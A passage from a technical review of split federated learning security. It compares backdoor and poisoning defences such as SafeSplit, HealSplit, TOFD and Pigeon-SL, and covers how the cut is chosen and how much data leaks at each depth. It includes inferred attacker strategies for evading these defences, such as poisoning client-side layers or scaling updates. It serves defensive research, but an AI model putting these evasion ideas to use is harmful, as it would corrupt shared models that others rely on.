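2. **Rotation.** The server treats each version's weights as one long vector and computes the angle between every pair, *θ_ij* = arccos(*h_i* · *h_j* / (‖*h_i*‖ ‖*h_j*‖)). For each version it adds up the *N*/2 + 1 smallest angles, then measures how fast this total is changing.
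3. **Rollback.** The server accepts the newest version if it is among the *N*/2 + 1 lowest scores on both tests. Otherwise, it goes back to the latest version that passes. The next client starts from that version, with the client-side layers that belong to it.

Rieger and colleagues argue that a backdoor contradicts what the model has already learned, so planting one requires large changes. New behaviour mostly affects the low frequencies, while the angles should reveal an unusual change of direction. They also say that the size of an update does not affect the rotation test, but this does not follow from the formula. The formula compares whole versions of the weights, so a larger step in the same direction usually gives a larger angle.

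The table shows their main results, with two malicious clients out of ten. GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs. The trigger was a rectangle in every row except the first.

| Data | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, SafeSplit | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, SafeSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, striped background | 59.3% | 0.0% | 66.6% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 66.4% |
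| MNIST | 86.2% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.3% | 0.1% | 76.8% | 76.5% |
| GTSRB | 30.0% | 0.6% | 58.0% | 63.7% |

Three defences adapted from federated learning, including Krum, failed to stop the attack on CIFAR-10. Without an attack, accuracy after 50 rounds was 66.6% with SafeSplit and 69.3% without it. With ten clients, each of SafeSplit's tests always rejects four of the last ten versions, so the server can be expected to discard honest work even when nobody is attacking.

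Rieger and colleagues also tested attackers who know the defence. Some added a penalty to their training loss to keep the angles or the low-frequency changes small, but the success rate stayed at 0%. Others put the backdoor only in the client's last layers, which the server cannot see, but that attack failed even without a defence.

These tests leave out an attack on the client's first layers. A malicious client could train *g* to turn triggered images into smashed data typical of class *t*. It can compute examples of that data from its own images of the class, so it does not need the server's gradients, and the change would not show in *h*. This is an inference, and the attack may be impractical at shallow cuts, since the client's first part in the ResNet-18 tests had only 9,536 of the network's 11.2 million weights. A deeper cut would give the attacker more weights to train, and in SFL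 the attacker could also scale up *g_k* so that the change survives averaging.

*ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025), a later defence from the same research group, does inspect the client's layers. Each client receives several recent versions of the client-side layers and adds its own after training. It scores them all by their frequency content, removes the most suspicious and passes on the rest. A malicious client might skip the check, so each client must supply a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that it ran the check correctly without revealing the weights. Sheybani and colleagues report attack success rates below 6%, with less than ten seconds of added time for a client-side model of a million weights. The method requires no assumption about how many clients are malicious, but it too is for clients that take turns training.

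### Why rollback suits sequential training

Parallel training largely avoids the need for rollback. In SFL-V1, every copy of *h* starts the round with the same weights, so the server can compare the updates directly and leave a suspicious one out of the average before any other client has trained on it.

SFL-V2 is closer to SafeSplit's setting because all clients update a single *h*. The main server could save a version of *h* after processing each client, but restoring it would not undo the malicious client's changes to *g_k*, which go to the fed server separately. The main server would have to signal to the fed server which upload to exclude. The other clients may also have updated their own layers with gradients from the poisoned *h*. SafeSplit avoids both problems because each version of *h* has a matching set of client-side layers, and no other client trains until the check is over.

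The fed server could examine each *g_k* directly, without ZORRO's proofs, unless encryption hides the individual uploads. All of this follows from the protocols, but none of these papers tests it.

### Clients that hold different features

*SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defends a different arrangement, in which clients hold different features of the same records. For example, one company may know a customer's income and another the customer's repayment history. The server has the labels and combines the clients' activations for each record into one vector. It then filters these vectors before training *h*.

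The server first compresses the vectors to two dimensions, using a method that keeps similar vectors close together, then expands them with a non-linear function that widens the gap between clean and poisoned ones. It finds the median of each coordinate and the smallest radius *R* around that central point that contains half of the vectors. Because half is too few to keep, it enlarges the radius to

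*R′* = (1 + 1/(*α* + *σ*))*R*

and discards everything outside. The variance *σ* of the vectors should rise when some are poisoned, which makes the enlargement smaller. With the default *α* = 1.5, the radius can grow by at most two thirds.

In tests with one malicious client out of four, SecureSplit cut attack success rates from 43–94% to 2–9% across five attacks and four image datasets. One attack was designed to evade SecureSplit by searching for the largest trigger that would still fall inside the radius. With three malicious clients out of eight, attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 4% to 14% of the time.

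These results do not transfer directly to SFL. In the main tests, honest clients supplied three of the four parts of each vector and the server supplied the correct label, whereas an SFL client supplies the entire activation and the label. The attacks also poisoned only 1% of the records by default, and at most 10%, so clean vectors were always the majority. A malicious SFL client can poison more than half of a batch, which would put the median among the poisoned examples if the server filtered each client's batch separately. Filtering all clients together might avoid this but could remove honest examples of rare classes when data is non-IID. SecureSplit's non-IID tests varied which features the clients shared, not which classes they had.

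Dou and colleagues also adapted SecureSplit to U-shaped training and tested it in SafeSplit's set-up, where ten clients take turns and two are malicious. The attack success rate was 4% to 8% with SecureSplit and 15% to 32% with SafeSplit. On MNIST, the attack succeeded on 23% of triggered images with SafeSplit, although Rieger and colleagues had reported 0%. Dou and colleagues may not have tuned SafeSplit as carefully as their own method, but the difference is large enough to cast doubt on whether SafeSplit's near-zero results hold outside its original tests.

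### Weighting clients by reputation

The available test closest to SFL comes from *USPLIT-VQA* (Syfullah and Khalil, 2026), a system that answers questions about images. It uses U-shaped training with five clients and one shared set of server layers. As described, the algorithm updates the server layers after every batch, much as SFL-V2 does, but has no step that averages the client-side layers.

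After each round, the server compares the average gradients that the clients' data produced for its layers. A client whose gradient points in nearly the same direction as the others' gains reputation, and one whose gradient is unusual loses it. Repeated good or bad scores have a growing effect. In the next round, the system multiplies client *k*'s loss by

*W_k* = exp(*R_k* − max*_j* *R_j*)

where *R_k* is the client's reputation. The most trusted client has a weight of 1.

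The robustness test used medical images with questions in English. Each malicious client changed 30% of its labels and put an 8 × 8 white square on 20% of its images. The table gives the attack success rate.

| System | No attacker | 1 malicious client | 2 malicious clients | 3 malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped, weighted | 0.6% | 0.6% | 83.5% | 94.2% |
| U-shaped, unweighted | 0.6% | 44.1% | 95.3% | 96.3% |
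| Federated learning | 0.6% | 3.9% | 93.0% | 97.0% |

Weighting stopped a single attacker, reducing its influence by 98%, and clean accuracy was four points higher than without weighting. It failed against two attackers, although they were still a minority, probably because clients planting the same backdoor produce similar gradients, so each makes the other look less unusual.

The method also reacts slowly. With the default settings, five rounds of bad scores can reduce an attacker's weight by only about 10%, and training lasted 20 rounds. A more deliberate attacker might cancel the weighting. In the U-shaped version the client computes the loss, so it could ignore its assigned weight or send larger gradients. The similarity score would not change, because it depends only on direction. To prevent this, the server would have to apply the weight itself and limit the size of the gradients.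 Syfullah and Khalil did not test this kind of attacker.

### What is known about SFL itself

None of these experiments measures a trigger attack on the standard protocol, in which clients train in parallel and a fed server averages *g*. Xie and Lyu do test their defence on SFL, but none of their attack categories involves a hidden trigger.

Evidence from federated learning can fill part of the gap for SFL-V1, because poisoned images and labels produce the same update in both systems. Under plain averaging, a backdoor planted this way should work equally well in both. The results on adding attackers should then apply to SFL-V1 too, as long as the attackers do not scale up their updates.

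SFL-V2 may be more vulnerable to a single attacker. Without weighting, one malicious client achieved an attack success rate of 44.1% in Syfullah and Khalil's shared-server system, compared with 3.9% in federated learning. The comparison used one dataset, and the federated clients made three passes over their data per round.

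## Filtering poisoned smashed data and updates

A server can limit poisoning by rejecting contributions that look unusual. In federated learning, the usual method is robust aggregation, which replaces the plain average of the clients' updates. *ByzFL* (2025), which presents a software library for testing robust aggregation rules, describes their theory as mature. The rules that appear most often in work on SFL are the median, which takes the middle value for each weight; the trimmed mean, which drops the extremes and averages the rest; and Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours.

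All three compare weights, so the fed server can apply them to the uploaded *g_k*, but a malicious client can upload a normal-looking *g_k* and poison *h* through its smashed data. In SFL-V1, the main server can also compare its copies of *h* at the end of the round. By then, each copy has been trained on everything one client sent, so the server cannot drop the poisoned examples and keep the rest. SFL-V2 has no separate copies to compare.

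The table gives accuracy on MNIST from Xie and colleagues' comparison of these rules with their own defence, TOFD. The tests used evenly distributed data and 100 clients, 20 of them malicious.

| What the malicious clients poisoned | Plain averaging | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 10.73% | 88.85% | 91.96% |
| Client-side weights | 18.56% | 89.34% | 91.83% |
| Labels | 60.02% | 83.00% | 89.80% |
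| Smashed data | 91.87% | 75.13% | 77.91% |
| Inputs and smashed data | 10.69% | 75.94% | 78.90% |

The median and Krum prevented most of the damage from poisoned inputs, weights or labels. They did worse than plain averaging when only the smashed data was poisoned, and Xie and Lyu found the same when testing HealSplit. Krum may have done worse because it keeps only one update. If the poison does not make a malicious client's update stand out, Krum may select that update, whereas averaging would dilute it.

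Robust rules can also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Wan and colleagues, where clients held moderately different data, accuracy was about 73% with the median and 74% with the trimmed mean, but only 52% with Krum.

*Evaluating Security and Robustness for Split Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* tested defences from federated learning on SFL and added a filter for malicious smashed data. It concluded that well-chosen defences reduce the damage but that eliminating it is still difficult.

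### HealSplit: a neighbour graph over smashed data

In HealSplit, the server identifies and filters out poisoned examples by how they connect to the rest of the smashed data. Xie and Lyu observed that poisoned examples tend to form tight clusters with few links to clean ones.

1. It links two examples if each is among the other's *k* nearest neighbours. The link's weight is exp(−‖*z_i* − *z_j*‖²/2*σ*²), where *σ* is the median distance between pairs in the graph, so closer examples have stronger links.
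2. It gives each example an anomaly score by repeating the calculation *r_i* ← *α* Σ*_j* *r_j*/*d_j* + (1 − *α*)*v_i*. The sum runs over the example's neighbours, *d_j* measures how well connected neighbour *j* is, and *v_i* is a base value. PageRank, the method that Google developed to rank web pages, works the same way.
3. It flags examples whose scores fall below a threshold. The threshold adapts to the distribution of scores but never exceeds a set percentile, which limits how many examples the server can flag.
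4. It trains a generator on the smashed data that it judged clean in the current round, and uses the generator to make replacements for the flagged examples.
5. A *student* network checks each replacement. The server uses only those that the student classifies confidently and in agreement with the label.

The student network learns from two teacher networks, one of which models clean data. The other learns to predict whether an example is poisoned, which client sent it and which class it belongs to, so that it picks up patterns that malicious clients share.

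If a cluster has no links to the rest of the graph, its scores circulate only within it, and once they settle, their total equals the total of the cluster's base values *v_i*. Isolation alone therefore does not lower the cluster's average score. The server must either use base values that favour examples it has some reason to trust or stop the calculation early.

In Xie and Lyu's main MNIST test, two of ten clients poisoned both inputs and smashed data. Accuracy was 93.88% with HealSplit and 9.19% with plain averaging. DnC was the best of the other defences at 76.34%. It removes updates that stand out along the main directions in which the updates vary. Much of HealSplit's advantage came from checking the replacements well, since its accuracy fell to 74.38% without the teachers. On CIFAR-10, the full method reached 53.87% under the same attack.

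It is less clear how HealSplit stops poisoned weights, because none of its steps inspects the weights that clients upload. A malicious client can send unpoisoned smashed data and corrupt *g_k* just before uploading it, so the main server would not detect the corruption until averaging had spread it. Xie and Lyu nevertheless report 95.99% accuracy under weight poisoning, compared with 44.74% for plain averaging.

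They also give a theorem that replacing flagged examples reduces the variation between gradients. It applies only to a client whose share of poisoned examples equals the average over all clients. If some clients are honest and the others poison all their examples, no client meets that condition.

### TOFD: comparing each class with past data

For each class, TOFD (*target-oriented feature decoupling*) records the mean *μ* and standard deviation *s* of the smashed data it has accepted. It computes these for each dimension after compressing the data to fewer dimensions. In every round, the server does the following for each class.

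1. It computes the same statistics for each client and measures their distance from the record. For these simplified distributions, the squared distance is ‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₂‖² + ‖*s*₁ − *s*₂‖².
2. It marks a client as suspicious if this distance is unusually far above the median for all clients. The cut-off is about three standard deviations.
3. It gives suspicious clients a second chance, because honest clients may have unusual data. It measures how far the trusted clients' combined distribution would shift if the suspicious client joined them. If the shift is no larger than the one caused by removing the most influential trusted client, the server accepts the client.
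4. It checks the remaining suspicious clients' examples one by one, and rejects those that lie too far from the record. The limit is looser for classes in which trusted clients differ more.
5. It updates the record with the accepted examples, which get a weight of 20%.

The server also trains a *guidance model*, with the same structure as *h*, on the rejected examples. It then trains *h* on accepted examples while pushing its predictions on rejected ones away from the guidance model's:

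*L* = *L*_CE − *λ* KL(*R*(*z*) ‖ *h*(*z*))

*L*_CE is the ordinary classification loss on accepted examples. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much the predictions of the guidance model *R* and *h* differ on rejected examples, and *λ* is 0.2. This step is meant to counter poison that enters through the averaged client-side weights. It could also do harm if the filter rejects honest examples, because *R* learns the correct answers for them and *h* is trained to differ from *R*.

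Xie and colleagues measured what each part of TOFD contributes when clients poison both inputs and smashed data. On evenly distributed MNIST, the full method reached 85.81%. Dropping all of a suspicious client's data instead of checking each example lowered this to 77.20%, while leaving out the guidance model lowered it to 84.39%. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping the examples that passed the check.

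Against single-type attacks, TOFD beat Krum by only one to three percentage points when the attack poisoned inputs, weights or labels, but by 17 points when it poisoned smashed data. If an operator expects only mislabelled data, Krum is much simpler and nearly as good in these tests.

### The two papers disagree about HealSplit

HealSplit did much worse in the TOFD tests than in its own paper. The two papers share two authors, Yuhan Xie and Chen Lyu, so neither gives an independent assessment. Both used MNIST, ResNet-18, evenly distributed data and 20% malicious clients, but other settings differed.

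| | Xie and Lyu | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 10 | 100 |
| Training epochs | 100 | 300 |
| Batch size | 64 | 128 |
| HealSplit, inputs and smashed data poisoned | 93.88% | 80.34% |
| HealSplit, labels poisoned | 96.72% | 67.17% |
| HealSplit, labels and smashed data poisoned | 93.88% | 49.53% |
| Krum, weights poisoned | 15.91% | 91.83% |
| Median, inputs poisoned | 46.42% | 88.85% |
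| DnC, inputs and smashed data poisoned | 76.34% | 10.62% |

Other defences' scores also differ between the two papers. Krum and the median perform far better in the later paper, while DnC falls from the best of the older defences to roughly the level of guessing. When Xie and Lyu increased only the number of clients, HealSplit's accuracy stayed high, while DnC's fell considerably. That matches DnC's lower score in the later paper but not HealSplit's. Neither paper tests batch size or training length separately, so the reason for HealSplit's lower score remains unclear.

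The disagreement affects which defence an operator should choose. Against label poisoning, HealSplit scores 14 points higher than Krum in its own paper but 23 points lower in the other. TOFD's lead over HealSplit under combined poisoning, 85.81% to 80.34%, is small compared with the differences between the two papers' scores for the same method.

### Pigeon-SL: training separate groups

*Pigeon-SL* (Park, Quek and Seo, 2025) presents a method for split learning in which clients take turns, and it does not need to identify the malicious clients. If at most *N* clients are malicious, the server randomly divides all the clients into *N* + 1 non-overlapping groups. Each malicious client can spoil only one group, so at least one group contains only honest clients, by the pigeonhole principle that gives the method its name.

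Every group starts the round from the same weights and trains its own copy of the model. The server measures each copy's loss on a validation set that it gave to all clients beforehand. It keeps only the copy with the lowest loss and forms new groups for the next round.

The last client in a group could send honest smashed data for the validation images and then pass on corrupted weights. To catch this, the first client in each new group runs the validation images through the weights it has received and sends the result to the server. At least one of these *N* + 1 clients is honest, so the server can detect that the smashed data has changed. It then goes back and selects another group. A malicious client could presumably report false smashed data to make the server reject an honest group's work.

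The counting argument guarantees that at least one group is honest, but not that an honest group wins. Park and colleagues argue that a mixed group can win only if its model performs well anyway. That makes sense for poisoning that lowers accuracy, but a backdoor leaves the loss on ordinary images almost unchanged. Malicious clients also have the validation images and could train on them to improve their group's score. Both weaknesses are inferences, because the tests covered only false labels, noisy smashed data and reversed gradients.

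When four malicious clients out of 20 replaced most of their smashed data with noise, ordinary split learning failed to learn anything on CIFAR-10, but Pigeon-SL trained successfully. Its accuracy and speed fell as the number of malicious clients rose.

Pigeon-SL wastes computation because it discards most of the training done in each round. With 20 clients in five groups, it keeps the training of only four clients. An extended version, Pigeon-SL+, trains the winning group four more times to make up for this. According to Park and colleagues' formulas, clients in this example do 1.6 times as much computation per round with Pigeon-SL as with ordinary split learning, and 2.4 times as much with Pigeon-SL+.

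The same argument works for SFL if the servers average each group separately. Park and colleagues included this version for comparison. It was stable on MNIST but slower than Pigeon-SL, and on CIFAR-10 it learned very slowly under every attack.

### Attackers who know the filter

Both HealSplit and TOFD lose accuracy against attackers who adapt to them. Against HealSplit, the attacker chose poisoned smashed data whose anomaly scores resembled those of clean data. Xie and Lyu report a noticeable drop in accuracy, which they attribute to the missed examples also contaminating the generator and the student. HealSplit still beat the strongest other defence.

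The attacker on TOFD kept its shift within the margin the server allows for unusual honest clients, so some poison passed the filter and its effect built up over the rounds. Xie and colleagues report that TOFD still outperformed the other methods on all five datasets. Both papers plot these results without stating the accuracies, so it is hard to judge how much protection remains.

TOFD's formulas suggest that it may be vulnerable to stronger attacks. The server tests each suspicious client separately, so 20 malicious clients could each stay within the margin and together cause a much larger shift. The server would also add the accepted poison to the record it uses in the next round, so the attackers could move the standard step by step. The published test may include some of these effects, but it does not measure them separately.

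### Telling poison from unusual data

A hospital that uses a different scanner or treats patients with a rare disease may send smashed data as unusual as an attacker's. Every filter described here can therefore reject honest clients when data is non-IID.

In the TOFD tests under smashed-data poisoning, HealSplit's accuracy fell from 93.59% with even data to 80.86% with moderately uneven data, while TOFD's fell only from 95.35% to 92.09%. TOFD's class-specific margins seem to help, since replacing them with one average margin lowered its accuracy under combined poisoning by 5.3 points on even data and 7.3 points on uneven data.

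These figures do not show how often the filter rejects honest examples. Xie and colleagues also report a detection rate, but it is only the share of poisoned examples that the filter catches, so a filter that rejected everything would score 100%. Overall accuracy can stay high while the model gets worse for one hospital with unusual patients.

*LightSplit* tested a simpler signal, in which the server compares the average direction of each client's activations with that of all clients. Clients planting a backdoor stood out by well over three standard deviations, regardless of the number of clients, the share of malicious ones or the amount of poisoned data. The signal failed when most clients had data from only a few classes, because the difference fell below three standard deviations, even when clients sent unprotected smashed data.

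Pigeon-SL assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution. If they don't, an honest group may lack some classes and have a high loss on the shared validation set, and a group with a malicious client but more varied data could be selected instead. TOFD's record depends on smashed data being comparable from round to round, which it would no longer be if the cut moved.

### The conflict with confidentiality

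HealSplit and TOFD need smashed data that the server can read, but a passive server can use the same data to reconstruct images. Most ways of protecting the images therefore make the filters less useful or impossible to run. Neither paper tests its filter on protected smashed data, so much of what follows is inference.

Noise hides the distances that the filters measure. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking* reports that a privacy budget of *ε* = 0.1 blocked reconstruction. With the Gaussian noise formula given earlier and *δ* = 10⁻⁵, that budget requires noise in each dimension about 48 times as large as the greatest possible distance between two images' smashed data, so a graph of nearest neighbours would be almost random. TOFD averages over many examples, which cancels some of the noise, but its check of individual examples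 would have the same problem.

Encryption and secret sharing prevent the server from reading *z*. The server could in principle measure distances on encrypted data, but sorting and comparing those distances would add to an already heavy computation. ShieldFL, a federated learning defence, compares encrypted weight updates. In the TOFD tests, it reached 92.93% under weight poisoning but 69.10% under smashed-data poisoning, so comparing encrypted weights does not replace filtering smashed data.

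The same conflict affects weights, because the median, trimmed mean and Krum all need the individual uploads that secure aggregation hides.

U-shaped training removes the labels that TOFD uses to sort smashed data by class and that HealSplit uses to check replacements, so defences for this version have to use other information. Syfullah and Khalil compare gradients, and SafeSplit compares successive versions of the server's layers.

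Some defenses against data reconstruction still allow filtering. In the *LightSplit* test, malicious clients stood out just as clearly after random projection had shrunk the smashed data, probably because such projections roughly preserve distances. Projection makes reconstruction less accurate but does not prevent it.

Clients could also run the filter themselves and prove that they did, as Sheybani and colleagues require for checks on the client-side layers. A similar proof could show that *z* was computed by applying the agreed *g* to an image with valid pixels. This would rule out activations that no image can produce, but not poisoned images or false labels.

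Pigeon-SL creates its own privacy risk, even though it does not inspect the training clients' smashed data. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the server knew 3,000 validation images and received their smashed data from every group in every round. The server could train an inverse network on these pairs, without a substitute for *g*, and use it to reconstruct the clients' private images from their smashed data.

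## How the cut is chosen and how leakage changes with its depth

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers fixed the cut before training. With dynamic partitioning, software chooses it, usually to finish each round sooner or to save a device's battery. Many of these systems do not account for privacy, so how much a client reveals can depend on its processor, its network connection and even room temperature.

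### What goes into the choice

Wen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Training Latency Minimization for Model-Splitting Allowed Federated Edge Learning*, have the server choose a cut for each client so that the slowest client finishes as early as possible. In slightly simplified notation, client *k* needs this much time for a round:

*T_k* = 2|*g_k*|/*r_k* + *m_k*(*C_k*/*f_k* + *S_k*/*s_k* + 2|*z_k*|/*r_k*)

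The first term is the time to download and upload the client's layers, where |*g_k*| is their size and *r_k* is the data rate. For each of its *m_k* examples, the client performs *C_k* operations at speed *f_k*, and the server performs *S_k* operations at the speed *s_k* that it reserves for this client. The last term is the time to send the smashed data and return its gradient. Moving the cut changes the size of the client's layers, the size of the smashed data, and both workloads. If the client runs every layer, the server's work and the smashed data disappear, which leaves ordinary federated learning.

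The formula has no term for leakage. A faster connection shortens transfer times, so the difference in computing speed matters more, which favours giving the server more layers. A phone that moves to better Wi-Fi could therefore get a shallower cut and send smashed data that is easier to invert. This follows from the formula, but Wen and colleagues do not discuss it.

*DFL*, by Samikwa, Di Maio and Braun, also accounts for energy use and chooses a new cut for every device in every round. The system uses the time the device and the server need for each layer, the upload and download speeds, and the power the device draws while computing, sending and receiving. It minimises a weighted sum of training time, energy use and the model's loss, with weights the operator sets beforehand. On a test bed of small networked devices, it reduced training time by up to 48% and energy use by up to 62.8% compared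 with federated learning and SFL.

In *P3SL*, Fan, Yoon and colleagues (2025) let each client choose its own cut. The client measures its energy use and peak power at every cut, but tells the server only which cut it has chosen. The clients take turns training, so the system is not strictly SFL, but it has the most detailed published link between the cut and privacy.

Other systems use different criteria. *DynSL* describes FedAdapt, in which a reinforcement-learning agent chooses the cut, and AdaptSFL, which chooses both the cut and how often to average the client-side models. *Optimizing Split Federated Learning with Unstable Client Participation* (2025) gives each client the cut that burdens it least, under a limit on total time. *When Is Shallow Enough?* (2026) estimates whether the shallowest cut is good enough for a client, using signals such as how stable its activations are over time.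 These signals track how well the client is learning and don't measure how easily a server could invert its smashed data.

All these systems rely on figures that have to be taken on trust. A server using Wen and colleagues' method can time the network connection itself, but it would probably have to rely on the client to report its own processing speed. DFL uses timings from benchmarks run on the devices and assumes that the devices' power figures, measured beforehand, never change. P3SL requires less from clients, but they have to trust the server, the party they want protection from, to estimate how much each cut leaks.

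### Handing over layers and averaging unequal models

In DFL, the cut moves between rounds. Each device uploads its layers, the server averages them and works out the next cut, and the device downloads the layers it will now run. If the new cut is deeper, the device receives layers that the server has been training, and if it is shallower, the server takes over layers that the device has been training.

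A layer may also have an *optimiser state*, which the training method uses to compute the next update. Momentum, for example, keeps one running average per weight, and Adam, a widely used method, keeps two. Samikwa et al. and Wen et al. write their updates as plain gradient descent, which keeps none, and count only the weights when they calculate transfer times. With Adam, sending the state with the layer would triple the amount of data transferred, while leaving it behind would mean the new holder has to rebuild the averages from scratch. How much either choice matters in SFL is an open question, since neither paper tests it.

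Clients with different cuts also upload different numbers of layers, so the server cannot average the uploads directly. Wen and colleagues join each client's layers to the server-side layers that were trained with them, forming one complete model per client. The server then averages these models, weighted by each client's amount of data. This works whether the client or the server trained a given layer, but the server has to keep a separate copy of its layers for every client, as in SFL-V1.

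Fan and colleagues keep one shared server model instead. Every five epochs, clients upload their layers, and the server fills in any layers a client lacks with its own versions, then averages them. In their main test, only two of the seven clients had a cut deeper than position 5. For layers beyond that position, the average counted the server's version five times and each of the two clients' versions once. The clients do not receive the average, so their layers stay personalised.

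Samikwa and colleagues average layer by layer, but only within clusters of devices whose layers have learned similar things. A related problem is that server layers may receive activations from several depths. *When Is Shallow Enough?* adds a module that maps these activations into a shared space.

The cut can also change between rounds while staying the same for all clients. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-and-Computation Efficient Split Federated Learning*, use a learned policy that picks one cut per round from the state of the wireless channels. Their server also averages the gradients for the smashed data and broadcasts the result to all clients. They argue that the client-side models then stay identical and need no averaging. However, the gradient for a client's weights also depends on that client's inputs, so the models should still diverge unless something else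 synchronizes them.

### Two scores for similar images

*Structural similarity* (SSIM), which several of the earlier experiments used, compares small patches of two images *x* and *y*:

SSIM = (2*μ_x μ_y* + *c*₁)(2*σ_xy* + *c*₂) / [(*μ_x*² + *μ_y*² + *c*₁)(*σ_x*² + *σ_y*² + *c*₂)]

Here *μ* is a patch's average brightness, *σ*² is its variance, and *σ_xy* is the covariance, which is high when the two patches get lighter and darker in the same places. The constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ prevent division by very small numbers. The final score is the average over all patches.

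*Feature similarity* (FSIM) compares edges and other outlines in two images. For each pixel, it uses *phase congruency*, which picks out edges and corners whatever their contrast, and the gradient magnitude, which measures how sharply the brightness changes. If one of these features has the values *a* and *b* in the two images, their similarity is (2*ab* + *c*)/(*a*² + *b*² + *c*), where *c* is a positive constant. FSIM multiplies the two similarities and averages the result over the image, giving more weight to pixels on strong edges. The score runs from 0 to 1. Because none of its parts can be negative, even unrelated pictures score well above zero, so small differences in score mean more than they appear to.

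### Leakage at the first ten cuts of VGG16

Fan and colleagues measured leakage by running UnSplit, which estimates the image and the client's weights together, on VGG16 with CIFAR-10. They tested ten cuts before training and again after 30 and 60 of the 100 epochs. FSIM fell as the cut got deeper and hardly changed during training. They plotted the scores for all ten cuts but gave exact values only for the five that clients chose in the main test. Noise here means Laplace noise with the given *σ*, which the client adds to its smashed data.

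| Cut | Last operation on the client | FSIM without noise | Noise added (*σ*) | FSIM with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First convolution | 0.53 | 2.15 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Normalisation and ReLU | 0.53 | 1.65 | 0.36 |
| 3 | Second convolution | 0.43 | 1.15 | 0.36 |
| 5 | First pooling | 0.41 | 0.2 | 0.37 |
| 10 | Second pooling | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.35–0.36 |

These cut numbers include normalisation and pooling layers as well as convolutional ones, so even cut 10 comes after only four of VGG16's 13 convolutional layers. Most of the fall in FSIM came between cuts 2 and 3.

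P3SL sets the noise before training, in four steps.

1. The server runs UnSplit on public images at every cut, with noise levels from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.05, and records the FSIM scores in a table.
2. It gives the reconstructed images to a well-trained classifier, and finds the FSIM score below which the classifier does worse than guessing.
3. For each cut, it picks the smallest amount of noise that keeps FSIM below that threshold, and sends the list to the clients.
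4. Each client chooses the cut that minimises *α* FSIM + (1 − *α*)*E*, where *E* is its energy use and *α* is how much it cares about privacy. It considers only cuts that will not overheat the device.

FSIM is below 1, while the energy figures reach hundreds of kilojoules. So the client has to rescale them for *α* to have much effect, but the formula doesn't include this step.

Overheating can matter more than the client's preference. A Jetson Nano, a small computer board, could go no deeper than cut 2 in a 30 °C room with its fan off, while the same kind of board could reach cut 10 at 20 °C with its fan on. One Raspberry Pi had a strong preference for privacy (*α* = 0.7) but could run only the first cut, so it had to add more noise than any other client.

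The server then trains the model and checks its accuracy. If accuracy *A* is below the target *A*_min, the server multiplies every noise level by 1 − 2(*A*_min − *A*), so a shortfall of five percentage points reduces the noise by 10%. Clients then choose their cuts again, and the process repeats until accuracy reaches the target. The loop never checks whether FSIM is still below the privacy threshold, so accuracy takes priority over privacy.

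With seven clients, the model trained with P3SL reached 90% accuracy, compared with 84% to 86% for three systems that did not consider privacy when choosing the cut. The comparison favours P3SL because Fan and colleagues gave the other systems noise of 2.5 at every cut, more than any P3SL client used. The clients' FSIM scores totalled 2.52 with P3SL and 2.55 to 2.63 with the others. The difference is at most 0.016 per client on average, less than the 0.025 that Fan and colleagues give as an example of a significant improvement.

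The choice of attack is a bigger problem. UnSplit also failed on ResNet-20, where SDAR recovered recognisable images even when the client held 15 of 20 layers. A low score at cut 10 may therefore show only that UnSplit is weak there, and noise of 0.02 could be far too little against a stronger attacker. A server could build the same table with SDAR, which would probably change both the noise levels and the cuts that clients choose.

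### Counting parameters instead of measuring leakage

Liang and colleagues use a much simpler privacy rule, which they take from earlier work on split learning. In every round, the cut has to satisfy

log(1 + *φ*/*q*) ≥ *ε*

where *φ* is the number of parameters in the client-side model and *q* is the number in the whole model. (In the traffic formula earlier, *q* stood for the size of the smashed data.) The threshold *ε* has nothing to do with the privacy budget in differential privacy. If the client holds the whole model, the left side is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. For small client-side models, it is almost equal to the client's share of the parameters.

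Liang and colleagues tested thresholds of 0.001 and 0.0001, which a client meets by holding about 0.1% and 0.01% of the model. Li and colleagues' version of VGG-11 shows how little this guarantees. With the cut after the second layer, the client holds 76,000 of 9.8 million weights:

log(1 + 76,000/9,800,000) ≈ 0.0077

The cut passes the stricter threshold by a factor of almost eight. Yet Li and colleagues used the client-side weights to attack smashed data from this cut and recovered CIFAR-100 images with an error of only 0.005.

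The rule counts parameters and does not measure how well images can be reconstructed. Adding weights to the server's layers lowers the score, although the client sends the same smashed data. Pooling layers have no parameters, so moving the cut past one leaves the score unchanged, even though the first pooling layer in VGG16 shrinks the smashed data to a quarter of its size. Liang and colleagues justify the rule by citing evidence that images are harder to reconstruct from deeper layers, but they do not run a reconstruction attack.

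The privacy threshold matters in their system because most of the other goals favour shallow cuts. Their analysis links smaller client-side models to better convergence. On MNIST, accuracy after 100 rounds was about 95% with the first cut and 82% with the fourth. A threshold that almost any cut can meet does little to stop the system from choosing a shallow one.

### Fisher information

A formula can also estimate leakage from how strongly the smashed data responds to the input. Maeng, Kariyappa and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information*, assume that the client adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ*. Let *J* be the matrix that records how much each number in the smashed data changes when each pixel changes, and let *d* be the number of pixel values. The *diagonal Fisher information leakage* is

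dFIL = Tr(*JᵀJ*)/(*dσ*²)

where the trace, Tr(*JᵀJ*), is the sum of the squares of all the entries in *J*. Leakage is high when small changes to the image cause large changes in the smashed data, or when there is little noise to hide them. For an *unbiased* attacker, whose guesses would average out to the true image over many draws of the noise, the mean squared error satisfies

MSE ≥ 1/dFIL

The client can solve the formula for the amount of noise a given cut needs to reach a chosen dFIL, without running an attack. But if the client adds no noise, *σ* is zero and dFIL has no finite value, so it cannot measure leakage from the undefended smashed data of standard SFL.

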